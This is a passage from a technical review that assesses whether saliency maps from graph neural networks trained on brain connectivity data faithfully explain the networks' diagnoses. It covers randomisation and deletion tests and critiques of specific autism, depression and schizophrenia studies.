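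√(½ Σ_n (√a_n − √b_n)²)

It is 0 for identical maps and 1 for maps with no region in common.

Grad-CAM could fail the randomisation test on a brain graph because it multiplies its weights by the features of the chosen layer. In a GIN, which sums the features of neighbours, a region with many neighbours can have large features even when the network's weights are random. The map may then highlight well-connected regions both before and after randomisation. Passing the test is much weaker evidence than failing it, because a map can change completely and still be wrong both times.

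In a label randomisation test, researchers shuffle the diagnoses, train a new network on them and compare its map with the original. If the two maps are alike, the original probably reflects general features of the scans more than anything connected with the diagnosis. A difference is informative only if it is larger than the difference between the maps of two networks trained on the true diagnoses from different random starts.

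### Planting the answer

Researchers can also build data in which they know what determines the class. In one common dataset, each example is a random graph with either a five-node "house" or a five-node ring attached, and the class depends on which shape it is. Researchers then check whether the map gives the shape's edges higher scores than the other edges.

A planted shape tests faithfulness only if the network uses that shape. A network could learn to recognise houses and assign every other graph to the ring class. A map that highlights the ring would then match the planted answer without describing how the network works. Rezaei and colleagues make the same general objection to answers chosen by people.

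Careful design reduces the problem. In *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?*, Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni (2026) put two identical houses in every graph and made the class depend on the distance between them, so a network can't identify the class by counting houses. The mean accuracy of their GINs rose from 0.62 with two layers to 1.00 with five. This is consistent with a task that requires information to travel between the houses, but it doesn't prove which edges each network uses. Another option, which Lago and colleagues call a white box check, is to apply the explanation method to a model simple enough to read directly, such as a decision tree, and compare the map with the model's known rules. This can expose a faulty method, but a method that works on a decision tree may still fail on a GNN.

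### Deletion creates unfamiliar inputs

The main objection to deletion tests is that the network never saw graphs with parts missing in training. Its output may change because the input is strange, even if the deleted part was unimportant. Zheng and colleagues give the example of a chemical group that makes some molecules mutagenic. The group has only two bonds, so keeping only that group gives the network a graph far smaller than the molecules it trained on.

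Changing edge weights can alter a network's prediction even when no edges are removed. In *Robust Surrogate Modeling for Explainable Graph Neural Networks*, Chen, Ni and colleagues (2025) took a GCN trained on graphs whose edges all had weight 1. They reweighted a graph it had classified correctly, giving the edges of the important shape a weight of 0.9 and the other edges 0.3, as an explanation method might do. The network then misclassified the graph.

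A random baseline only partly addresses the objection, because deleting ten neighbouring regions may produce a more unusual graph than deleting ten scattered ones. In *F-Fidelity*, completely random maps sometimes got better standard scores than maps that matched the known answer.

#### Why correlation matrices make this worse

In a correlation matrix, zero means that two regions' activity has no linear relationship. Setting all of a region's correlations to zero therefore describes a brain in which that region is uncorrelated with every other region. If the network has learned to treat weak connectivity as a sign of autism, this change will push its output towards autism, even for a person whose classification previously depended little on that region.

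Other replacement values have meanings too. *Extracting Interpretable Brain Biomarkers from Deep Learning Models Trained on rs-fMRI Data* calls the choice of baseline value critical and reports robust, faithful explanations with −1. For a correlation, −1 would mean that the activity of two regions moves in exactly opposite directions. The average value among healthy people makes the test easier to interpret, because the test then measures how the output would change if this part of a patient's scan looked typical of a control. Chan and colleagues mention this baseline for integrated gradients, a method that adds up gradients along a path from a baseline input to the real one.

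Correlations also constrain each other. If region A has a correlation of 0.9 with B and 0.8 with C, the correlation between B and C must lie between 0.46 and 0.98. Setting it to zero while leaving the other two unchanged produces a matrix that no three signals could have. Many networks do train on thresholded matrices, where zeros are common, but those zeros replace only weak correlations.

The constraint also means that deleting a connection doesn't remove all of its information. If the B–C connection is deleted, the A–B and A–C correlations still imply that B and C have a fairly strong positive correlation, and a network can use this.

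Deleting a whole region is difficult when node features are connection profiles, because each of the region's correlations (89 in a 90-region graph) also appears in another region's profile. Different ways of deleting the region leave different amounts of this information behind.

| What the researcher deletes | What the network still receives |
|---|---|
| The region's own features | Its edges, and its 89 correlations in the other profiles |
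| The region's edges | Its own profile, and its 89 correlations in the other profiles |
| The region's node, with its edges | Its 89 correlations in the other profiles |
| Its edges and all copies of its correlations | Similar signals from other regions |

The first three methods may show only a small effect for a region that the network relies on heavily. The fourth is the most complete, but it also changes the features of every other region, which makes the input less like the training data.

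### Smaller deletions and retrained copies

One reply is to delete fewer edges, so that the graphs stay closer to those the network trained on. In their robust version of Fidelity+, Zheng and colleagues delete a random fraction α of the highlighted edges and average the result over many random draws. For Fidelity−, they keep the highlighted part and delete a small random fraction of everything else. In their main experiments, they deleted 10% of the highlighted edges for Fidelity+ and 10% of the remaining edges for Fidelity−, and drew 50 samples.

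The researchers tested the scores on graphs where the correct edges were known. They damaged each correct set by removing some of its edges and adding wrong ones, then measured the rank correlation between the damage and the score. For Fidelity+, a perfect result would be −1, meaning that more damage always gave a lower score. Across four datasets and two types of network, the standard version's correlations ranged from −1 to 1. The robust version's were −0.99 or lower in seven of the eight cases. In the eighth, a GIN on a synthetic dataset, both versions tended to give higher scores to more damaged sets, so the robust version's small deletions don't always solve the problem.

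Deleting a random tenth of the highlighted connections may also be too weak a test for brain graphs. If hundreds of these connections carry overlapping information, the deletion may barely affect the output, even if the network relies on them as a group.

F-Fidelity, the later method from the same group, also changes the network. The researcher fine-tunes a copy of it on inputs with random parts missing, up to a fraction β of each input, and the test then never deletes more than that fraction. With 90 regions there are 4,005 connections, so β = 0.1 would allow at most 400 deletions. If the map highlights 1,000 connections and the test would normally delete half of them, it would delete 400 instead of 500.

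The extra training uses random gaps instead of gaps based on the map, so it avoids the leak in ROAR, and researchers can use one copy to compare any number of maps. Zheng and colleagues tested the method on images, time series and text. However, the copy is no longer the network that the map explains. The extra training could teach it to rely on different regions, so researchers would at least need to check that the copy and the original give similar outputs for intact scans.

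### What it means to remove a connection

Di Mauro and colleagues identified a further ambiguity. Even when everyone agrees on which edges to delete, there are two ways to delete them. Structural deletion removes an edge from the graph and recalculates everything that depends on it. Message suppression keeps the edge but sets the message it carries to zero.

Suppose a region has three neighbours and the network averages their messages, so each has a weight of 1/3. A researcher removes two of the edges, and the remaining neighbour's message is 6. Structural deletion strengthens the remaining connection, which the researcher meant to leave alone, by raising its weight to 1, so the region receives 6. Message suppression keeps the weight at 1/3, so the region receives 2.

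Di Mauro and colleagues proved that the two methods agree for a GIN with sum aggregation, which gives every neighbour a fixed weight. They can disagree for a GCN, whose weights depend on degree. They can also disagree for GATv2, a later version of the graph attention network, because its attention weights must sum to one. The readout can cause a similar disagreement when a researcher removes a whole node. In the three-region example, setting region A's features to zero leaves the probability at 0.79. Removing A entirely raises it to 0.88, because the mean then covers only two regions.

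To find out how much this matters in practice, they used integrated gradients to build two edge rankings, one for each kind of removal. They tested each ranking with both kinds of removal on molecules, online discussions and synthetic graphs. In 10 of 11 combinations of dataset and network, the kind of removal used in the test affected how the two rankings compared. In nine of the 11, each ranking scored higher on the test that used the kind of removal it was built for. In nine further combinations, which used GIN, theory predicts no difference, and the only differences were rounding errors.

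The experiment did not include Grad-CAM or brain scans, but GCNs are common in brain studies and the same ambiguity applies to them. Grad-CAM takes its derivatives with the graph fixed, so the GCN's degree-based weights stay fixed too. Message suppression may therefore suit Grad-CAM better than structural deletion as a test. Di Mauro and colleagues regard neither method as correct in general. They recommend that researchers report the kind of removal, the unit removed, the output and the class, and try both kinds of removal when the research question doesn't determine which to use.

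### Whether the measures are interchangeable

Azzolin and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about faithfulness measures in general. They proved that, for some networks and graphs, changing which deletions a test allows can move a map's score across its entire range. In an experiment with three networks that produce their own explanations, changing the deletions changed which network ranked first. But the networks' scores differed by only a few points, often within the variation between training runs, so the proof is stronger evidence than the experiment.

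Azzolin and colleagues also found that neither Fidelity+ nor its robust version penalises a map for including irrelevant edges. Suppose only one highlighted edge matters. If the test deletes each highlighted edge with a probability of 30%, it deletes the important one 30% of the time, whether the map highlights two edges or two hundred. They propose deleting a fixed number of edges instead. If the test deletes one edge, the chance of deleting the important one is 1/2 in a map of two edges and 1/200 in a map of two hundred. When they enlarged one network's explanations from the top 30% of edges to the top 90%, the robust Fidelity+ score rose from 18 to 21, while their measure fell from 54 to 34.

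An injective network keeps different inputs distinct at every step, and Xu and colleagues designed the GIN with this property in mind. Azzolin and colleagues proved that the only strictly faithful explanation of how such a network classifies a graph is the entire graph, because every part has some effect on the output. A map of 20 regions out of 400 can then be faithful only to a degree, and researchers have to decide how large an effect to leave out.

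## What evidence do brain-imaging studies usually give for their maps?

Researchers usually defend a saliency map by pointing out that earlier studies linked the highlighted regions to the same disorder. *Applications of interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* (Munroe, da Silva and colleagues, 2024) reviews 75 studies that explained deep-learning models of brain scans, of which GNNs are only one kind. In 26 studies, the researchers did not check whether the explanations made biological sense. In another 31, they checked only qualitatively, often by comparing the regions with earlier reports. In the other 18, they measured agreement with a reference of some kind.

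Numerical checks are even rarer for GNNs. Of the 65 studies that Chan and colleagues reviewed, six used objective measures of how robust their maps were. They mostly measured whether explanation methods agreed, what happened when features were removed, and how many features the map highlighted.

### Three examples

Arslan and colleagues classified sex from the brain scans of 2,873 women and 2,557 men in UK Biobank, a large British health study. Their 55 regions are components, which are sets of voxels whose activity varies together, even if they lie in separate parts of the brain. The network averaged 88.06% accuracy over ten rounds of cross-validation. Across the rounds, CAM almost always ranked the same four regions near the top.

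The researchers took this consistency as a sign of robustness. However, a map that favoured well-connected regions regardless of training would also be consistent, and they acknowledged that they had yet to separate the effect of the graph from that of the node features. They also argued for the map on the grounds that all four regions belong to the default mode network, which is active when a person is at rest, and that an earlier study had found stronger connectivity there in women.

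That study, *Sex Differences in the Adult Human Brain* (Ritchie, Cox and colleagues, 2018), also used UK Biobank, so many people probably appear in both studies. Its connectivity analysis included 4,004 people and used the same number of components and the same type of correlation. The match therefore comes close to comparing the map with a standard statistical test on the same data.

A match was also easy to get, because studies have reported sex differences in many brain areas. Arslan and colleagues say the earlier study also found stronger connectivity in men in sensorimotor and visual areas, so a map of those areas would have matched too. *Multilevel Mapping of Sexual Dimorphism in Intrinsic Functional Brain Networks* reports sex differences in 60–80% of the networks tested, including every part of the default mode network. *An atlas of trait associations*, a later UK Biobank analysis,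 reports the largest differences in the somatomotor network, while in the default mode network some connections were stronger in women and others in men. Ritchie and colleagues calculated a sex difference for each of the 55 components. Correlating those values with all 55 CAM scores would be a much harder test than placing four regions in a network.

*Graph Convolutional Networks Reveal Network-Level Functional Dysconnectivity in Schizophrenia* (Lei, Qin and colleagues, 2022) covers 505 patients with schizophrenia and 907 controls from six sites. Its GCN had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy for patients and for controls) of 85.8%, compared with 80.9% for a support vector machine. The researchers averaged the CAM scores over people and reported the ten highest-scoring of 90 regions. These were mainly in the striatum, amygdala and medial frontal cortex, and the researchers related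 the striatum to the theory that abnormal dopamine signalling causes psychotic symptoms.

The support vector machine's top ten were mainly in the temporal cortex and other cortical areas. Lei and colleagues found earlier reports to support this list too, linking temporal lobe volume to symptoms. Both lists could be right, because two classifiers can use different information from the same scans. But if the literature supports two largely different lists, its support is weak evidence that a list is correct.

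Lei and colleagues also compared patients with controls directly. In patients, the putamen and pallidum on both sides had lower nodal efficiency, meaning less direct routes to the rest of the network. Efficiency in these four regions correlated with the severity of negative symptoms, such as social withdrawal, while none of the support vector machine's regions showed such a correlation. These findings are better evidence about schizophrenia than a match with earlier studies, but the group difference would exist whether or not the GCN used it. The researchers tested only the top ten regions, so the results don't show whether the other 80 differ less.

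In the 2026 depression study, Qin and colleagues trained their network mainly on 533 people from one site and tested it at two others, where its accuracy was 66% and 67%. At the first test site, it detected only 29% of patients on average, and labelling everyone as depressed would have given 55% accuracy. The researchers used Grad-CAM to check whether the network "predominantly relies on neurobiologically plausible regions". The top 14 regions included the hippocampus, amygdala, insula, putamen and fusiform gyrus on both sides, and the paper cites earlier depression research for each group of regions.

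The paper also describes this version of Grad-CAM as having constraints that make the regions align with established knowledge, but the published formulas contain no such constraints. If they did, agreement with the literature would be built in and could not count as evidence.

Unlike most researchers, Qin and colleagues also deleted each region's signal in turn, retrained the network and tested it at the second site. Accuracy fell from 67% to between 61% and 66% when they deleted a single region, and to 60% when they deleted all 14. They call this "definitive evidence" that the regions drive the predictions, although their discussion section calls the region analysis descriptive and exploratory.

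The second description fits the results better. The standard deviations of these accuracies range from 3 to 11 percentage points, as large as most of the drops. Deleting the right amygdala alone lowered accuracy by 6 points, almost as much as deleting all 14 regions. Guessing would give 50% accuracy at this site, so the network kept more than half of its advantage over guessing without any highlighted region. Most importantly, the researchers never deleted 14 other regions for comparison, so deleting any 14 could cause a similar drop. They also retrained the network, so the test provides more evidence about the scans than about the original model.

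### How often a random list matches

Suppose earlier studies have linked 40 of the 116 regions in the AAL atlas to a disorder, and a map's top ten regions are completely random. On average, 10 × 40/116 = 3.4 of them will be "known" regions. The probability of exactly k matches is

P(k) = C(40, k) × C(76, 10 − k) / C(116, 10)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The table adds up these probabilities, and repeats the calculation for a list of 60 known regions.

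| Matches in a random top ten | 40 known regions | 60 known regions |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 98.8% | More than 99.9% |
| At least 3 | 74% | 96% |
| At least 5 | 23% | 67% |
| At least 7 | 1.9% | 19% |

Three or four matching regions in a paper are therefore no more than a random list would usually contain. With 40 known regions, seven out of ten must match for the result to fall below the conventional 5% threshold.

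For autism, 40 is probably too low. Chan and colleagues' tables list more than 25 structures, including the precuneus and the pallidum. Almost all exist in both halves of the brain, so a researcher who accepts a match on either side can count more than 50 regions as matches.

Real maps also tend to highlight the same structure on both sides of the brain, as Qin and colleagues' list does, so matches often come in pairs. If the 116 regions formed 58 pairs, 20 of them known, a random map that picked five pairs would have a 22% chance of at least six matching regions, compared with 8% for a map that picked ten regions separately.

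These calculations count only matches, as papers tend to do. A fair comparison would also count the known regions that the map leaves out. In their summary of earlier depression research, Chan and colleagues mention the posterior cingulate cortex, precuneus, anterior cingulate cortex and dorsolateral prefrontal cortex. None of these is in Qin and colleagues' top 14. The posterior cingulate and precuneus are central to the default mode network, but Qin and colleagues do not treat their absence as a miss. They describe the highlighted regions as interacting closely with that network, which would be true of much of the brain.

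### Plausible maps can be less faithful

Even a match far better than chance might have little to do with the model. Thomas, Ré and Poldrack (2022), in *Comparing interpretation methods in mental state decoding analyses with deep learning models*, trained image-based networks on three fMRI datasets, with 44 to 58 people in each, to identify what a person was doing or experiencing, such as moving a foot or feeling pain. They measured plausibility by comparing each map with a standard statistical analysis of the same scans, and separately measured faithfulness by testing whether the network needed the highlighted voxels.

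In general, the more faithful methods gave less plausible maps. Integrated gradients and methods that pass the output score back through the layers were more faithful. Methods based on plain gradients, and Guided Grad-CAM, which combines Grad-CAM with a modified gradient map, agreed better with the statistical analysis. This may be because the statistical analysis marks every voxel that responds to a task, while a network may need only a few. A faithful map would then leave out many voxels that an expert expects to see.

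These networks were not GNNs and did not diagnose disorders, so the ranking of methods may not carry over to brain graphs. The result still contradicts the assumption that the more plausible of two maps is more faithful. Munroe and colleagues note that Guided Grad-CAM can also fail the parameter randomisation test.

### When agreement counts

Agreement between a map and the regions researchers expected is evidence for the map if that agreement is much more likely when the map is right than when it is wrong. To meet this condition, researchers can list the regions they expect before they train the network, decide in advance what counts as a match, and report both matches and misses. They can then compare the number of matches with the number expected by chance.

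A random list of brain regions is the easiest baseline to beat. Maps from an untrained network, or from one trained on shuffled diagnoses, would be a stricter baseline because they share any tendency of the method to favour strongly connected regions. If the real map matches the literature no better than these maps do, the match does not come from what the network learned about the disorder.

Agreement is also stronger evidence when the reference is reliable. Some people in the ADNI dataset had scans before and after they developed Alzheimer's disease, and the difference between the scans shows where their brains changed. Munroe and colleagues describe several studies that compared maps with these differences. Maps from generative models, which produce a healthy or diseased version of a scan, matched the differences much better than maps from CAM or integrated gradients. Psychiatric disorders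 have no comparable reference. Even in Alzheimer's disease, a close match shows that the map highlights affected tissue, but the network could still be relying on something else.

### How far studies agree with each other

If many maps pick up the same features of a disorder, separate studies should report some of the same regions and connections. Chan and colleagues collected the features reported for four disorders. Some of the 65 studies covered more than one disorder, so the counts below add up to more than 65.

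| Disorder | Studies | Regions reported repeatedly |
|---|---|---|
| Autism | 42 | Precuneus, superior temporal gyrus, thalamus, prefrontal cortex, cingulate cortex |
| Depression | 20 | Pallidum, lingual gyrus, precentral gyrus, superior frontal gyrus, thalamus |
| Schizophrenia | 11 | Medial superior frontal gyrus, lingual gyrus, calcarine fissure, anterior cingulate gyrus, middle frontal gyrus |
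| ADHD | 4 | Middle frontal gyrus |

For autism, each region in the table appeared in more than three of the 42 studies. No connection matched exactly across the autism studies, and none recurred across the depression studies. The two ADHD studies that reported connections both found weaker links between the frontal and temporal lobes, but named different pairs of regions.

Chance could explain much of the agreement on regions. About 25 of the 42 autism entries list regions, typically four or five each. The 90-region AAL atlas has 45 structures in each hemisphere. If 25 studies each picked four of those 45 structures at random, about eight structures would appear in four or more studies. Chance is a less likely explanation for the precuneus, which appears in seven entries, including both autism studies that used Grad-CAM. But those two studies, like most of the others, drew their scans from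 ABIDE, so they may share participants as well as a method.

The review also includes an earlier Grad-CAM study of depression by Dai and colleagues. Two of the three regions it reported, the left insula and the right amygdala, are among Qin and colleagues' 14. Three regions picked at random from 90 would include at least two of those 14 about 6% of the time. The overlap is suggestive, but both studies used REST-meta-MDD, so they are not independent either.

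### Innocent reasons for disagreement

Disagreement between studies doesn't prove that their maps are unfaithful. The autism studies used about a dozen atlases or atlas versions, and a connection between two regions in one atlas may have no exact counterpart in another. This may partly explain why broad regions recur across studies while connections do not, although broad regions are also easier to match by chance.

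The patients differ too. The sites in ABIDE had different rules for including people, and some excluded women. The proportions of ADHD subtypes also vary between datasets. Networks trained on different patients might learn different patterns, and faithful maps of those networks would then highlight different regions.

Reporting only a few features also hides agreement between studies. Some papers list their top 30 features, while others mention only a few in passing. Suppose 200 of the 4,005 connections in a 90-region graph matter, and two studies each report five of the 200 at random. Every connection they report is correct, but the chance that they have at least one in common is only 12%.

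Different atlases and patients can't explain every disagreement between maps. One team studying schizophrenia applied two new methods to the same 184 scans with the same atlas, and the two resulting lists shared no connections. Each method had its own network, so each list could still be faithful to its network, but at least one would then be a poor guide to which connections matter most in the disorder. Chan and colleagues recommend publishing the scores of all features, ideally for each person. Others could then check whether two maps agree beyond the few top-ranked features.

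## Do the highlighted regions matter when brain classifiers are tested directly?

A few research groups have tested the maps of brain classifiers by deleting connections, shuffling diagnoses or randomising weights and measuring the effect. In several of these tests, the highlighted regions or connections affected the output, and in one they affected it more than randomly chosen connections did. The tests mostly covered GNNExplainer and integrated gradients, and none included Grad-CAM.

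### GNNExplainer and integrated gradients

GNNExplainer looks for the smallest part of a graph that still leads the network to the same prediction. It gives every edge a mask value between 0 and 1, multiplies the edge weights by these values and runs the masked graph through the trained network. Starting from random values, it adjusts the mask to minimise

−log p(c | A ⊙ M) + λ Σ M_ij

A holds the edge weights, M is the mask, ⊙ multiplies them entry by entry, and c is the class the network originally predicted. The first term is small when the network still predicts c from the masked graph. The second term, weighted by λ, pushes the mask values towards zero, so only edges that help preserve the prediction should keep high values. The method can learn a mask for node features in the same way. Unlike Grad-CAM, it must solve a small optimisation problem for each explanation.

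Integrated gradients is closer to a plain gradient map but avoids one of its weaknesses. Suppose a logit is four times a connection's strength until the strength reaches 0.5, and then stays at 2. For someone with a strength of 0.8, the derivative is zero, so a plain gradient map gives the connection no credit. Integrated gradients moves the input in small steps from a baseline x′ to the real input x and averages the derivative along the way:

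IG_k = (x_k − x′_k) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_k dα

With a baseline of 0, the derivative is 4 for the first 62.5% of the path and 0 for the rest, so its average is 2.5. Multiplying by 0.8 gives a score of 2, which is how much the connection raised the logit. With many features, the scores add up to the difference between the logits for the real input and the baseline.

### Does the map depend on what the network learned?

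The group behind the review by Chan and colleagues also developed RE-CONFIRM, the broadest set of tests for maps of brain graphs. *Evaluating XAI algorithms* reports results for four GNNs on ABIDE and ADHD-200: a GCN, a GAT, GraphSAGE (which processes a node's own features separately from its neighbours') and ChebGCN (which can use information from beyond a node's immediate neighbours in one layer). The group tested GNNExplainer, integrated gradients, the GAT's attention weights and guided backpropagation, a gradient map that discards negative gradients at every ReLU.

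The table shows the range of results across the networks on ADHD-200. The first three columns are Hellinger distances between maps, where 0 means the maps are identical. Fidelity+ is based on the top 20 features.

| Method | Random weights | Shuffled labels | New random start | Fidelity+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | 0.21–0.41 | 0.14–0.24 | 0.01–0.02 | 0.20–0.35 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.14–0.32 | 0.12–0.27 | 0.01–0.02 | 0.14–0.20 |
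| Integrated gradients | 0.09–0.37 | 0.18–0.61 | 0.01–0.02 | 0.18–0.29 |
| Attention (GAT only) | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.13 |

Every map changed when random weights replaced the trained ones, but some changed little. The smallest distance between the original and new maps was 0.09, for integrated gradients on the GAT. Which network's maps changed most depended on the dataset. With GNNExplainer, the GCN's maps changed more than any other network's on ADHD-200 (0.41) and less than any other's on ABIDE (0.16).

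#### How to read a distance of 0.15

After the group shuffled the labels, 16 of the 17 combinations of method, network and full dataset had distances between 0.12 and 0.27. *Evaluating XAI algorithms* calls these distances low, which would mean that the maps hardly depend on the diagnoses, but whether that is right depends on the shape of the maps.

If each map gives equal scores to 20 regions and zero to all others, the distance is the square root of the fraction of those 20 regions that differ. A distance of 0.22 then means the two maps share 19 of their 20 regions. Under this assumption, a network trained on meaningless labels has almost the same map as one trained on real diagnoses.

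If the scores are spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, two unrelated maps have a distance of only about 0.10, because every region gets a sizable share of the total in both. If the scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the distance is about 0.33. Distances from 0.12 to 0.27 could therefore come from maps that are nearly identical or from maps that have nothing in common. The rank correlation between the maps would help distinguish these cases.

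The distance after a new random start is a better baseline. For every method except attention, shuffling the labels changed the map at least four times as much as a new random start did. This suggests that most of the maps reflect something the networks learned from the diagnoses. For attention, the two distances were nearly the same, at 0.16 with shuffled labels and 0.14 with a new random start.

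The exception among the 17 was integrated gradients on ChebGCN, with a distance of 0.605. For maps with 20 equal regions, this would mean about seven had changed. Guided backpropagation and GNNExplainer gave only 0.118 and 0.137 for the same type of network on the same dataset, so the high value may reflect the method more than the network. It could also come from an unusual training run, which can't be ruled out because the results have no error margins.

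The average maps for patients and for controls were also very similar, with distances below 0.04 for every method except attention. This may not be a fault, because a network can use the same connection to recognise both groups, for example by treating a weak connection as a sign of autism and a strong one as a sign of its absence.

### Does deleting the highlighted part change the output?

RE-CONFIRM's Fidelity+ scores vary widely between networks. With GNNExplainer, the GCN's score was 0.35 on ADHD-200 but 0.02 on ABIDE, the autism dataset. If Fidelity+ here is the fall in probability after deletion, removing the top 20 features hardly affected the network's output on ABIDE.

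The GCN's Fidelity− on ABIDE was only 0.006, so keeping just the highlighted features also left the output almost unchanged. One explanation is that the scans contain so much overlapping information that the 20 features are sufficient but not necessary. Another is that the network gives everyone a probability close to 0.5, so no deletion could change it much. Random deletions would help distinguish these explanations, but the published results do not include them.

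#### Deletions with a random baseline

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2026) did include a random baseline in *Directed graph neural networks with partial directed coherence for seizure prediction*. They trained a GNN to recognise the period shortly before an epileptic seizure. Its nodes are electrodes on the scalp, not regions in an fMRI scan, and its directed edges estimate how strongly activity at one electrode influences activity at another. The network was 97.7% accurate when trained on other recordings from the same patient, and 82.8% accurate for patients who were not in its training data.

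The researchers ranked the edges with GNNExplainer, integrated gradients and GradientSHAP (a related method that averages over many baselines), and also at random. They then deleted the highest-ranked edges, from 10% to 80% of the total, and in a separate test kept only those edges. They used 8,160 short segments of recordings from 68 patients that the network had not trained on, and repeated the experiment five times. At every percentage, deleting the edges GNNExplainer ranked highest lowered the accuracy and the probability most, and keeping only those edges preserved both best.

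This is good evidence that GNNExplainer's edges mattered to the network, but the comparison favours the method in two ways. GNNExplainer chooses its mask to preserve the prediction, which is almost exactly what the second test measures. Zhao and colleagues also multiplied the mask by the original edge weights, so strong edges tended to rank highly even if their mask values were average. A ranking by edge weight alone might also beat random order, so including it would show how much the learned mask adds.

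In *GAT-LI*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2021) trained a graph attention network on fMRI data from 505 people with autism and 530 controls in ABIDE. They then perturbed the features ranked highly by GNNExplainer, a plain gradient map, and DeepLIFT, which compares each unit's activity with its activity for a baseline input. GNNExplainer performed best of the three.

Hu and colleagues used it to learn a mask for the node features instead of the edges. The features are the connection profiles of 110 regions, so each correlation between two regions appears twice, once in each region's profile. The two copies can receive different scores, and perturbing only one leaves the other available to the network.

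#### The thalamus in depression

The strongest direct evidence about a particular region comes from research on depression. Gallo, El-Gazzar and colleagues (2023), in *Functional connectivity signatures of major depressive disorder*, used data from 2,338 people in REST-meta-MDD, a Chinese dataset, and 1,039 in PsyMRI, a separate international one. They trained a graph convolutional network (GCN) on each dataset, with 112 brain regions as nodes, connection profiles as features and the strongest 50% of connections as edges. Balanced accuracy averaged 61% across the datasets and three types of classifier.

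The researchers then used GNNExplainer to find the ten connections that most influenced the GCNs in each dataset. They also deleted one region's connection profile at a time from the test scans to see how far accuracy fell. They repeated the training and testing ten times for each region.

Four connections were in the top ten for both datasets. Three joined the left and right sides of the same region (the thalamus, the front of the supramarginal gyrus and the medial frontal cortex), and the fourth joined two neighbouring visual areas on the right. Two random lists of ten would share fewer than 0.05 connections on average, so chance is very unlikely to explain the overlap.

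It is harder to rule out that GNNExplainer would highlight these connections even in a network that had learned nothing about depression. Three of the four join matching regions on the left and right, which tend to have strongly correlated activity in almost everyone, and the method might highlight strongly correlated regions in general. Running it on networks trained with shuffled diagnoses would show whether it does.

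The deletion test provides separate support for the thalamus. Two regions were among those with the largest drops in both datasets:

| Deleted region | Drop in PsyMRI | Drop in REST-meta-MDD |
|---|---|---|
| Thalamus | 6.3 points (SD 2.2) | 4.6 points (SD 1.1) |
| Heschl's gyrus | 6.0 points (SD 3.9) | 4.1 points (SD 1.5) |

These drops are large for such weak classifiers. A network with 61% balanced accuracy is only 11 points better than guessing, so losing the thalamus would remove between two-fifths and three-fifths of that advantage. The thalamus drops are also several times larger than their standard deviations, unlike most of the drops in Qin and colleagues' study.

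However, the drops are not separate shares of the network's performance. In PsyMRI, the two regions' drops add up to about 12 points, roughly the network's entire advantage over guessing, although 110 other regions remain. The regions may provide overlapping information, or deleting any profile may disrupt the network somewhat. Such disruption matters less when comparing regions, because the researchers deleted all 112 profiles in the same way.

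The test may also understate how much the networks rely on a region, because Gallo and colleagues left that region's correlations in the other regions' profiles.

None of the four connections that GNNExplainer found in both datasets includes Heschl's gyrus, which processes sound. The two methods' results therefore agree on the thalamus but not on Heschl's gyrus. A list based only on GNNExplainer could have missed this region, even though deleting it was almost as damaging as deleting the thalamus.

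Finding the thalamus in two independent datasets is much better evidence than finding it in two studies of the same scans, but it doesn't mean that the networks learned the same rule. A GCN trained on PsyMRI was only 54% accurate on REST-meta-MDD, and one trained on REST-meta-MDD was 56% accurate on PsyMRI. Both networks could rely on the thalamus even if much of what each learned applies only to its own dataset.

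### Removing connections and retraining

*Identification of critical brain regions for autism diagnosis from fMRI data* (Vidya, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) compares seven methods using data from 884 people in ABIDE. It uses remove-and-retrain, which mainly tests what information the data contain. The classifier, which is not a GNN, takes a plain list of 1,000 correlations, compresses it in two steps to 100 numbers and classifies the person from those.

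The researchers set between 1% and 99% of the correlations to zero, starting with the highest-ranked, and then retrained the classifier. Using zero as the replacement value causes fewer problems here than in a test without retraining, because a correlation that is zero for everyone contains no information.

Accuracy fell fastest with integrated gradients, followed closely by DeepLIFT and two related methods. LIME, which fits a simple model to the classifier's outputs on altered copies of a scan, did little better than random removal. In an earlier version of the work, *Explainable AI for Autism Diagnosis* (Vidya, Gupta and colleagues, 2024), the difference was already visible after the researchers removed the top 1% of features, or about ten correlations.

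Vidya and colleagues suggest that LIME failed because altering individual connections disrupts patterns across the whole brain. But GNNExplainer also alters the input, and it outperformed gradient methods in the tests by Hu and colleagues and by Zhao and colleagues. A simpler explanation is that LIME has to estimate 1,000 coefficients from a limited number of altered scans, which can make the estimates very noisy.

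#### An accuracy of 98.2%

The classifier's reported accuracy was 98.2%, far above the average of 76.1% that Chan and colleagues found in GNN studies of autism. Vidya and colleagues note that earlier deep-learning models that used all the correlations directly reached at most 66.8%. They attribute part of their result to excluding people who moved too much, which raised accuracy from 91% to 98.2%.

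Another possible explanation is that information about the test set leaked into the classifier during feature selection. The researchers used a support vector machine to choose, from the 6,670 correlations between 116 regions, the 1,000 that best separated people with autism from controls. They describe this step before the division into training and test sets, and do not describe repeating it within each training set, so they may have used the diagnoses of people in the test set to choose the features.

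Such a leak can produce this accuracy from noise alone. If all 6,670 values were independent random numbers, unrelated to autism, the two groups among the 884 people would still differ slightly on each value by chance. On the 1,000 values with the largest differences, the groups would typically differ by about 0.13 standard deviations. A score that added up these values, subtracting those that were lower in the autism group, would separate the groups by about four standard deviations and classify about 98% of people correctly. It would also work on people in the test set, because their diagnoses had helped to choose the values.

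The calculation doesn't prove that a leak occurred, and because real correlations overlap heavily, a leak would inflate accuracy by a different amount than calculated. The researchers could check for a leak by shuffling the diagnoses and repeating the whole procedure, including the selection. Without a leak, accuracy should then fall to about 54%, the share of controls in the sample.

If there was a leak, the ranking of methods could still be informative, because a map can faithfully show that a classifier relies on chance differences. But the claim that visual areas are a sign of autism would be much weaker. Vidya and colleagues support this claim by noting that the same areas stood out under three ways of processing the scans, but all three used scans of the same people and would share many chance differences. In the 2024 version, the researchers still planned to test the classifier on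 other data.

### Stability and agreement between methods

RE-CONFIRM also tests whether maps stay the same after small changes to the input. The researchers rewired some edges, added random noise to the node features and measured the cosine similarity between the old and new maps, where 1 means the scores have the same proportions. GNNExplainer scored 1.000 for every network on both datasets, and guided backpropagation scored at least 0.999. Integrated gradients scored between 0.45 and 0.79.

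A cosine similarity of 1.000 is weak evidence of robustness when the maps' scores are all positive and similar in size. Two unrelated maps with scores spread evenly between 0.9 and 1 have a cosine similarity of 0.999. GNNExplainer's mask values are always positive, so its maps could keep a very high similarity even if the order of the regions changed.

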